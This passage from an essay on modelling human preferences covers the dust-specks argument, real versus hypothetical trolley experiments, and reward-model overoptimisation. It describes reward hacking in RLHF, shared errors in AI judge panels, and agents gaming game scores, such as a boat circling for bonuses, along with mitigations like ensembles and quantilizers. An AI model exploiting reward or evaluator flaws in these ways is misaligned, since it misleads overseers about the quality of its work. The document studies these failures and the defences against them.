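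A trader could also exploit her. Suppose she faces A₁₀₀₀ and would pay one cent to move to any outcome she considers less bad. She pays to move to A₉₉₉, then to A₉₉₈, and so on until she reaches the torture. Since she thinks the torture is worse than the specks, she then pays to return to A₁₀₀₀, and has spent $10.01 to end up where she began. She could avoid this by foreseeing the whole series and refusing the first trade, but then she would be following a plan, and her rankings of pairs would no longer determine what she does.

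### Distrusting intuitions about large numbers

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), holds that nobody's intuitions about very large numbers deserve trust. He compares them to builders' intuitions about materials. Long experience with wood let people tell by eye whether a log would hold them, but building long steel bridges required engineering theory. Michael Huemer makes a similar case in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), which defends the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

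People respond weakly to numbers. In a 1993 study led by William Desvousges, people offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a hundredfold increase in birds hardly changes what people offer, their confidence that torture is worse than any number of dust specks in the eye is weak evidence that it is.

Broome and Huemer, however, want us to use theory to judge large numbers where intuition fails, as people did with bridges. If the best theory adds up harms, their view strengthens the spectrum argument, because it discredits the intuition against the argument's conclusion.

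Someone who wants to leave the question unanswered could apply the same doubt to the chain. A₂ already involves a trillion people, more than a hundred times the world's population. If judgments about such numbers are unreliable, almost every step is outside the domain of validity, and the argument fails soon after it starts.

A defender of the argument can answer by dividing the victims into groups. In the step from a million victims to a trillion, we can sort the trillion into a million groups of a million and pair each group with one of the original victims. In each pairing, we compare one person with the harsher pain to a million people with the slightly milder one, which involves no more people than the first step did. If the milder pain for a million is worse in one pairing, and what happens in the other pairings makes no difference, then the milder pain is also worse across all the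 pairings. The same division works at every later step.

A critic must therefore either deny that the groups can be judged separately or find a level of pain at which the comparison fails even for one group. Such a level might exist, perhaps where a pain that ruins someone's life becomes one that she can ignore. But the argument could use a number larger than a million, so the critic would have to claim that no number of people with the milder pain could be worse than one person with the harsher pain, even though the two pains hardly differ.

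The critic could instead admit that she can't locate the mistake. If she were 99.9% sure of each step, and her possible errors were independent, she would be only about 37% sure that all thousand steps were right. She could then reasonably trust her judgment about the torture and the specks more than the argument against it. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because every step relies on the same claim, that a slight relief for one person isn't worth a million more victims. If that claim is right at one step, it is probably right at many others.

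Her ranking may also be incomplete. If she can't say which of two neighbouring outcomes in the middle of the chain is worse, transitivity can't extend her ranking past that point. She can then consistently say that she has no view about whether the torture or the specks are worse. This seems the most defensible use of a limited domain, and it means the argument doesn't prove that her own preferences commit her to choosing the torture.

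Decisions well within human experience also raise the question of when many small harms outweigh a large one. Officials already have to decide, for example, whether to allow a painkiller that will relieve ten million headaches and kill one patient. Refusing to consider 3↑↑↑3 dust specks won't help them make that choice. Even an official who acts cautiously because her principles conflict must decide what counts as cautious.

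### From imagined dilemmas to real ones

The evidence so far is what people say about imagined cases. Nobody could run the torture case as an experiment, but Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a much milder conflict of the same kind. They tested whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, predict what people do when the victims are in front of them.

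At Ghent University in Belgium, 208 students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten imagined dilemmas. They also completed questionnaires on empathy, psychopathy and other traits. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, where each saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. No mouse received a shock.

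In the laboratory, 16% of the students left the shock on the five mice, compared with 34% of those who read the description. People were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the situation was real. This counts against a well-known theory that emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice one for many, since a real mouse should arouse more emotion than an imagined one.

Students who had approved of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no association). Among those who faced real mice, the ratio was 1.35, which could easily have arisen by chance. None of the personality measures, including empathy for animals, predicted the real choice either. However, students who had approved of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

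The students may not have believed the shocks were real. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure there would be no shocks. Only 12 claimed to have been completely sure, though, and most students felt very uncomfortable. Excluding the sceptics didn't change the results.

### What the critics found

The claim that imagined choices predict other imagined choices but not real ones is weaker than it first appears. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a clear association in one group and no clear one in another doesn't show that the two associations differ. When they compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point in their reply, but said the experiment was too small for this test and would probably have missed even a medium-sized difference. The students in the second group also seem to have answered the question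 about mice in the same sitting as the ten dilemmas, so a wish to be consistent may explain part of the association in that group.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a borderline association with the real choice, though Bostyn and Roets considered this measure flawed. Colman, Gold and Pulford noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared real and imagined dilemmas. In one of their experiments, the choice determined which children would receive donated meals. Bostyn and Roets replied that withholding a meal the experiment had provided differs from causing pain.

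*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that nobody tested how the students reasoned. The experiment counted pressing the button as "consequentialist", meaning that the student judged the act by its results, and leaving it alone as "deontological", meaning that the student thought it wrong to cause harm. But all the students may have weighed the options by the same process, and being in the laboratory may have made them readier to act. The button presses alone can't show which explanation is right, just as the smoker's purchases couldn't show whether he liked smoking.

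Later experiments have found some connection between imagined and real choices. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, describes the results with mice as mixed, citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered imagined trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier, and replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had always saved the larger number in the imagined dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to do the same in every bonus dilemma. When Dickinson counted only dilemmas in which someone would lose a bonus either way, the difference fell to about 7 points and the evidence for it was weaker. Because the stakes were tiny, the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour when the harm is serious.

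Bostyn's group also ran a study with human volunteers, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or give it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to imagined dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices, according to the paper, but Bostyn later called the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers.

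After watching the first shock, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first choice did not help predict the second, which is compatible with two-thirds of people repeating their choice. If about four-fifths of participants chose the more popular option both times, with the second choice independent of the first, about two-thirds would repeat their choice by chance.

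Participants' explanations included reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought two people would suffer less because they had each other. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A participant who switched may have cared all along about sharing the pain fairly, but could not show it until someone had already been hurt. A model fitted only to the first choice would treat him as inconsistent.

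## How can we tell that a model has left its domain?

A model can fit everything a person has done so far and still fail in the next situation, as the wealth model did with bets over $1,000. Anyone who relies on a model needs to detect this before acting. Possible signs are that the situation is far from the data, that models which fit the data equally well give different predictions for it, or that the person's answers change with the wording of the question.

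### Three tests on one commuter

Consider again the commuter and the three models of what a delay costs her. Suppose an app advises her when to take a taxi instead of her usual train. It has recorded what she did in 200 delays, which had an average length of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The three models fit these records about equally well. The first values every minute of delay at 30 cents, the second values a delay of t minutes at 28t + 0.2t² cents, and the third adds $5,000 to the first for the loss of her job if a delay lasts more than three hours. Here are some invented results for two delays:

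| Test | 10-minute delay | 4-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from her average delay | 0.5 standard deviations | 58 standard deviations |
| Cost of the delay according to each model | $3, $3, $3 | $72, $182, $5,072 |
| The most she says she would pay to avoid it, and the least she says she would accept to put up with it | $3, $4 | $60, $900 |

All three tests put the short delay inside the domain and the long one outside it, but they can come apart.

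Distance is the easiest to measure, because it needs neither a second model nor an answer from the woman. But it depends on what the app records. If the app doesn't record that she has a job interview that morning, the ten-minute delay is still only 0.5 standard deviations from her average.

Familiar features can also occur in an unfamiliar combination, like the warm rainstorm in Armstrong's town. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. For two readings x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, it is

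d = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)].

Suppose warmth and sunshine have a correlation of 0.9. A day that is 2 standard deviations warmer and sunnier than average has a distance of about 2. A day that is equally warm but 2 standard deviations less sunny than average has a distance of about 9, although neither reading is remarkable by itself.

Researchers have tried this test on reward models. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This sometimes leads to reward hacking, where answers score highly even though people would not like them.

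*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a language model's answers moved from those it gave before RLHF. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers, which exploit flaws in the reward model to score well, had moved much further than normal ones. The researchers relied on GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked. They found the pattern inside a reward model they had designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, but not inside a standard one. Distance therefore seems useful once someone has found the features that matter, which may be the hardest part of modelling a person's values.

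The woman's own answers are a more direct test, though nobody can use it on an unconscious patient. A tester could ask her about the same delay in different words, or give her the arguments for and against taking a taxi in both orders. Some instability is normal even in familiar situations, as with the students and their coffee mugs, so the tester should look for answers that vary more than hers usually do. Stable answers don't prove much. In the study of drowning birds, people's offers hardly changed with the number of birds, probably because they had barely considered it.

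### Measuring disagreement about values

A test for disagreement has to compare the models' estimates of a person's welfare as well as their predictions of what he will do. Suppose the liking model and the compulsion model both predict a 99% chance that the smoker will buy a packet tomorrow. The liking model estimates that the packet makes him better off by $5, while the compulsion model estimates that it makes him worse off by $20, a difference of $25.

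Models can also give different predictions of a person's behaviour while attributing the same preferences to him. Two models of the American visitor to Britain differed on which way he would look before crossing the road, but both included a preference for crossing safely, so the difference was no reason to doubt what he valued.

Values are harder to compare than predictions because models can use different scales. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to deal with this problem in reward models. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

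P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If one reward model scores two answers at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 103 and 101, both predict that people will prefer the first answer 88% of the time. The gap of 100 between the models is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the scores in each pair centred near zero. This gave the scores a common zero point, but models of a person's welfare often also lack a common unit.

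### When all the models share a mistake

The main weakness of the disagreement test is that models built from the same data or assumptions can agree and all be wrong. The commuter's three models were all trained on weekday mornings. On a Sunday outing, they would still estimate that a ten-minute delay costs her $3, even if she enjoyed the extra time with her friends.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for panels of AI judges. In the simplest version, each judge's score has three parts:

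score = true quality + shared error + the judge's own error.

If the errors are independent of one another and average zero, a panel of J judges has

variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) ÷ J

expected disagreement = Var(own) × (J − 1) ÷ J,

where disagreement is the average squared gap between each score and the panel's mean. The shared error does not appear in the second formula. For example, if four judges have a shared variance of 4 and an own variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of their average is 4.25. If they have no shared error and an own variance of 4, their disagreement rises to 3, but the error variance falls to 1. The panel that disagrees more is much more accurate.

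If five judges all give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish such cases, so a better statistical analysis of the scores would not help. Someone has to check the panel against an outside standard, but random errors in that standard look exactly like an error shared by the judges.

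Two outside standards with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but they may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges that they had kept out of the panel. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. The closest thing to an outside standard for a person's values is her own considered judgment, which can depend on when someone asks her, as it did in Margo's case.

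Shared errors are common in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges.

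### Why searching for the best option makes errors worse

A model's errors do more damage when someone uses the model to search for the best option. Suppose a travel agent uses a model to estimate how much a client would value each of 100 holidays, all of which are worth 0 to her. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks a holiday at random, its estimate will average 0. If he picks the holiday with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 2.5, but the holiday will still be worth 0. With 10,000 holidays, the highest estimate will average about 3.9. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse.

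When the holidays really do differ, a high estimate partly reflects quality and partly luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If true values and errors follow independent bell curves centred on zero, then

expected true value = estimate × Var(true) ÷ (Var(true) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, a holiday with an estimate of 4 is worth 2 on average. The client will probably be disappointed, but the holiday with the highest estimate is still her best bet.

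The search becomes harmful when the model makes larger errors about unfamiliar options, as models usually do far from their data. Suppose 100 familiar holidays are each worth 5, and the model estimates their values with errors of standard deviation 1. Another 100 strange holidays are each worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 10. The highest estimate averages about 7.5 among the familiar holidays and about 25 among the strange ones, so the agent will almost always choose a strange holiday, which is worth 0. Picking at random from the whole list would yield 2.5 on average. The search does worse than chance because it favours the options where the model's errors are largest.

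### What happens to reward models under optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. One way they optimised answers was to have the language model write n of them and keep the one a small reward model scored highest. As they applied more optimisation, the small models' scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

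For this method, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. They also found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but had no simple formula for this.

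Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K).

The logarithm arises because the best of N independent draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data can't support further optimisation.

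The researchers tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and it fitted well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker, since a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well. The researchers found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer trying to satisfy real people doesn't have.

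Disagreement among several reward models might show that they have left their domain. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested 25 reward models on each of several tasks. The models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But when two models from different initial training runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Averaging the models' scores helped. On one summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model made the selection, and 90% of the time when five did.

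Averaging the reward models' scores did not remove the errors that the models shared. About 8% of the answers in one set of human comparisons contained lists. After training against the averaged scores, the language model put lists in about half of its answers. On another task, its summaries doubled in length. The reward models all gave these habits high scores, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

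Work from 2026 confirms both the benefit and the limit of using several evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that a panel of evaluators produced a smoother training signal than a single evaluator, but late in training the panel's scores kept rising while the language model's accuracy on maths problems fell. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the panel's average score found a correct attempt for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one available. Panels of five did slightly better than single judges, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The language model tested was small and rarely solved a problem, so stronger systems might give different results.

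Another approach is to update the reward model as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this by giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the language model's current answers. This improved results in summarisation and chat, which suggests that distance from the data causes part of the problem. But reweighting old comparisons can't supply judgments about answers that nobody has compared.

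### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers often test a reward model on data like those it learned from. Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), proved that passing such a test does not guarantee good decisions. They showed that for any average error above zero, however small, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to very bad decisions when a system is trained to maximise its scores. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour.

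A model can have a low average error on a test and still fail under optimisation, because the test weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data, and optimisation changes how often it occurs. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the data and the model overrates it by 10 points, the mistake adds only 0.01 points to the average error. But an optimiser that finds that situation may produce it every time.

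*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a related example in which a model wrongly treats a means as an end. We can adapt it to the cellist. Suppose ordinary days are worth 0 to her. About every 100 days she gets a chance to play a concert worth 200, but she must first spend a dull day practising scales, worth −1. If she takes every chance, she gains 199 points in 102 days, or about 1.95 a day.

A model trained on her choices might treat practising scales as something she likes and score a day of it at 10. She practises on only one day in 102, so the model's average error is about 0.11 points a day, on a scale from −1 to 200. But the model scores endless practice at 10 a day, compared with about 2.06 a day for practising and then performing. An adviser who maximised this score would have her practise forever, which is the worst possible outcome for her. Van Roy describes a real case in which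 an AI system learned a video game from human comparisons. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, and it got stuck at the top.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low average error does guarantee good decisions. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that gains in the learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original system's answers. It is hard to know how close is enough, because a rare situation contributes so little to the average. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives more weight to errors on the answers that the optimised system will favour. That seems a better test, but it still requires knowing the correct scores for those answers.

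### Goodhart's law and Relative Goodhart

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Steiner illustrates it with an AI system that OpenAI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The boat drove in circles to collect the same three bonuses, crashed repeatedly, caught fire and never finished the race. In Breakout, by contrast, maximising the score led to skilful play. The score didn't exactly match what people wanted there either, but the game was too limited to have a high-scoring strategy they would consider bad.

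People usually explain Goodhart's law by comparing a measure with what someone truly values. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart. It is hard to use because nobody can observe a person's true values. Steiner also doubts that a single true set exists. He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, in which optimising one model of a person makes it diverge from other reasonable models of the same person.

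Suppose a helper follows the liking model and keeps supplying the smoker with ever cheaper cigarettes. The smoker's welfare rises according to the liking model and falls according to the compulsion model. The helper can see the gap between the two estimates grow without knowing which model is right. Relative Goodhart also describes the reward-model experiments well, since the gold scores came from another model.

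A realist about values could object that Relative Goodhart misses mistakes that all the models share. If scores rise on every reasonable model, there is no gap to find, but the person may still be getting something she doesn't value. Steiner could reply that a reader who finds the list-filled answers worse has a reasonable view, which the set of models should have included. This reply works when someone can examine the result, but it helps much less with an outcome nobody has experienced, because no one can yet supply the view that would reveal the mistake.

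## What should be done for a person when models of their preferences disagree?

A helper whose models of someone disagree still has to do something. Steiner gives the example of choosing the best meal for a person with ten models of her tastes. Nine models score an unfamiliar meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth scores it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten score a familiar meal 7. The helper's choice depends on how he combines the scores:

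| Rule | Familiar meal | Unfamiliar meal | Meal selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 101.8 | Unfamiliar |
| Median | 7 | 2 | Familiar |
| Minimum | 7 | 2 | Familiar |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 7 | −794.6 | Familiar |

The unfamiliar meal's scores have a standard deviation of about 299 and a variance of about 89,640, so even a much smaller penalty for variance would select the familiar meal.

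Steiner favours rules that give low scores more weight than high ones, or that penalise variance. He doesn't want a helper to act on one model in which he is ecstatic when other reasonable models of him are inconclusive.

### Averaging facts and averaging descriptions

Steiner accepts averaging when the models are rival guesses about a fact. Suppose nine of ten sealed envelopes contain $2 and the tenth contains $1,000. Someone who can take either $7 or a random envelope has good reason to take the envelope, because she has a one in ten chance of getting $1,000.

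But models of a person may be more like different ways of measuring a distance. A man's office might be 3 km from his home in a straight line and 5 km by road. Both are acceptable answers to how far away it is, so it would be a mistake to give each a 50% chance of being the true one. Their average, 4 km, is neither the straight-line distance nor the distance by road. If the ten models are all acceptable descriptions of the woman, the score of 1,000 doesn't mean that she has a 10% chance of a wonderful meal.

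This removes the usual argument for averaging, but it doesn't show that a pessimistic rule is correct. Steiner bases his caution on a meta-preference, the wish to stay in situations where the reasonable models of us agree. A woman who loves trying strange food may have the opposite meta-preference, at least about food. The helper would need evidence about which one she has.

### Does a good prior already discount the outlier?

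A Bayesian, who assigns each model a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, could object that the example goes wrong earlier, by treating all ten models as equally likely. If the tenth model has probability p, the unfamiliar meal is worth 2 + 998p on average, which exceeds 7 only if p is above about 0.5%. The woman has eaten thousands of meals and none was worth close to 1,000, so a sensible prior would make p far smaller.

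The formula that corrected the travel agent's estimates leads to the same conclusion. Suppose her meals vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the tenth model's errors about unfamiliar food have a standard deviation of 300. The corrected estimate is

5 + (1,000 − 5) × 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 300²) ≈ 5.02.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, applies similar reasoning to charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It defends its preference for strong evidence over high apparent expected value and argues that people who rely entirely on explicit formulas often make a fundamental mistake.

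Armstrong generalises the reply in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argues that someone with a good reason to use a pessimistic rule can build that reason into the models and then average them. Some things a person cares about simply add up. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything else to matter, and a third group, such as suffering, may become disastrous past some point. An average over models that include these possibilities is already cautious. Suppose nine models score a fish dish 8 and the tenth, which accounts for the woman's allergy, scores it −1,000. The mean is −92.8, so a helper who averaged the scores would reject the dish, while one who used the median, 8, would order it.

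In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski disagrees with Armstrong. He argues that mixing several flawed models produces another flawed model, which may also fail when someone searches hard for the option it scores highest. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the models is right, and Demski doubts that a true utility function exists for any of them to match.

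Even if one of the models were right, averaging them all could favor an option that scores badly on that model. Suppose the cellist's friend gives equal weight to the three theories of what makes her life go well. The 50 years in bed on the bliss drug then average 367, compared with 333 for the coma, 283 for the unhappy years of composing and 7 for the rehearsal. The friend would choose the drug although it scores 0 for achievement, which may be what matters most to the cellist.

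Armstrong replied to Demski that this happens only if value grows roughly in line with resources. If losing something essential causes a steep loss of value, an average that includes that loss will protect the essential thing. To protect achievement this way, the friend would need to score a life without it as a disaster, which requires her to know that achievement is essential.

The Bayesian reply is convincing for meals because the woman has eaten so many. A helper can compare past estimates with how much she enjoyed the food, and lower new estimates if the past ones were usually too high. Demski accepts that this calibration helps but points out that it can't correct extreme values that people have rarely encountered. Nobody has lived through 50 years on the drug, so the friend's conclusion depends almost entirely on a prior that no experience has tested.

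### Scores on different scales

So far, we have assumed that a score of 7 means the same thing in every model. If the friend doubles all the achievement scores, the achievement theory still ranks the options in the same order. But the average for composing rises from 283 to 617, which is higher than the drug's average.

Afrin and Shihab had to put AI judges on a common scale before averaging them:

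calibrated score = (score − judge's average) ÷ judge's spread.

They measure each judge's average and spread on separate data. They warn that converting scores to ranks is not enough to justify adding them, because the gap between first and second place may be much larger for one judge than for another. If gaps in the raw scores have no fixed meaning, someone has to fit each judge to a shared standard.

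The helper could check whether the ten models use the same scale by comparing their scores for several meals that the woman has rated herself. Their agreement about one familiar meal isn't enough, since even Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers agree at −40 degrees. If the tenth model turned out to score meals from 0 to 1,000 while the others used 0 to 10, its 1,000 for the unfamiliar meal would become 10 and its 7 for the familiar meal would become 0.07. The unfamiliar meal's mean would fall to 2.8 and the familiar meal's to 6.3, so even averaging would select the familiar meal.

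The cellist's friend has no such standard for the three theories, because one can learn little from ordinary Saturdays about how to compare 50 years of pleasure with 50 years of achievement.

The helper can avoid the problem by acting only when all the models agree on the ranking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* proposes a similar rule for uncertainty about probabilities. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution the person considers possible. Requiring the three theories to agree ranks the rehearsal above television but leaves both unranked against the drug. It also leaves the two meals unranked, because the tenth model disagrees with the others. When someone has to choose anyway, the paper's second standard compares the options by their lowest expected utilities.

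### Following the lowest score

Choosing the option with the best worst case is called maximin. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave one version a mathematical foundation. The paper begins with a puzzle about two urns, each containing 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B has black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 if she correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People are often indifferent about which colour to bet on but prefer to bet on urn A.

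No single estimate of urn B's contents can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A must think urn B is less than 50% likely to produce black. By the same reasoning, she must think it is less than 50% likely to produce red. But the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that she considers many probabilities possible and judges each bet by the worst of them. In symbols, the value of an option f is

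J(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

where C is the set of probability distributions she considers possible. If she thinks urn B could contain anything from 30 to 70 black balls, each colour has a 30% chance in the worst case. She therefore prefers urn A, where either colour has a 50% chance.

They prove that people choose this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Under the most distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, she can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name for urn B, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

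The theorem doesn't directly justify using the lowest of ten models' scores. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume one utility function and many probabilities, so their minimum compares amounts on a single scale. The helper has many utility functions, which may use different scales. If nine models score meals from 0 to 10 and the tenth scores them from 0 to 1, the tenth will almost always give the lowest score and so determine nearly every choice of meal.

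Maximin does protect against a model that overrates something. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a language model trained against the average of several reward models can still exploit one that scores bad answers too highly. Training against the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate those answers.

Under the worst-case rule, a single model that gives low scores can override all the others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that the rule is so conservative that it can reduce performance. Armstrong shows that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose nine models score a holiday in Italy 9 and a holiday at an airport hotel 3, while the tenth scores Italy 1 and the hotel 1.1. A helper who picks the option with the highest minimum score will book the hotel,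 and would still do so if the nine models scored Italy a million.

### Between the mean and the minimum

A variance penalty can produce absurd results. It can give an option a lower score than any of the models did, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. In our table, the unfamiliar meal gets −794.6 although no model scores it below 2. The penalty can even reject an option that every model rates at least as highly as the alternative. If nine models score a third meal 7 and the tenth scores it 200, every model rates it at least as highly as the familiar meal. But its mean is 26.3 and its variance about 3,350, so the same penalty reduces its score to about −7.

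Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that avoids this:

combined score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score ÷ β)).

The setting β controls how cautious the rule is. The result approaches the minimum as β shrinks towards zero and the mean as β grows. The familiar meal scores 7 at every setting, while the unfamiliar meal scores 3.1 when β is 10, 12.5 when it is 100 and 67.2 when it is 1,000. The helper should therefore switch to the unfamiliar meal when β passes about 47.

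The formula makes the choice between the mean and the minimum more systematic, but someone still has to choose β. Hahami and colleagues suggest reusing a similar setting from language model training, where developers already use it to limit how far the system moves from its original behaviour, but a helper choosing dinner has no such setting.

How much caution is sensible also depends on where the option came from. A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives the example of a driver crossing a minefield. If an opponent placed the mines where they would do the most damage, the driver should plan for the worst arrangement. Searching thousands of recipes for the one that a model of a woman's tastes scores highest has a similar effect, even though nobody planted errors in the model, because the search tends to find recipes the model overrates. The helper therefore has more reason to distrust a meal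 he found that way than one her friend recommended.

### Choosing from a trusted set

The helper can also limit which options he considers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from an answer's score if the answer differs from those a language model typically gives. Unlike a penalty for disagreement between preference models, this could catch an unusual answer that all of them overrate.

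Quantilizers use a trusted set of options more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might ordinarily take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%.

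Suppose the helper lists 1,000 dinners that the woman is equally likely to eat on an ordinary evening. One of them would make her ill, but the model gives it the highest score. Left to her habits, she would eat it 0.1% of the time. A helper who picks at random from the top 100 will serve it 1% of the time, and one who always picks the top-scoring dinner will serve it every time.

Taylor proved a general version of this. Picking from the top 10% can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. With the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Demski likes that this links selectiveness to knowledge, since someone more certain about what a person values can safely use a smaller fraction.

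The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a person's ordinary choices already have a 20% chance of ruining her, a limit of ten times that risk is useless. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Picking from the top 10% twice in a row can make a particular two-step plan a hundred times as likely as usual, and doing so ten times can make a ten-step plan ten billion times as likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

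They also miss good options that are rare. If a patient's only effective treatment is one that hardly anyone has tried, a random choice from the top 10% of ordinary treatments will seldom be that one.

### Avoiding strange situations by default

Armstrong proposes a different default in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. When the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer occur together, he would treat the situation as bad until shown otherwise. He observes that strong preferences usually come with many linked connotations. For example, we object to slavery partly because enslaved people suffer and want to be free. If someone created a race of beings who enjoyed serving, their servitude would not involve that suffering or desire for freedom. Armstrong sees no point in freeing such beings once they exist, but he thinks we have reason not to create them and should use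 robots without consciousness instead.

Suppose a drug would make a woman enjoy a job that she now finds degrading. Her contentment counts in favour of the drug in some models of her preferences, and her lost ambition counts against it in others. Armstrong's default would add a penalty for giving her the drug, so a helper whose models were evenly split would not give it to her.

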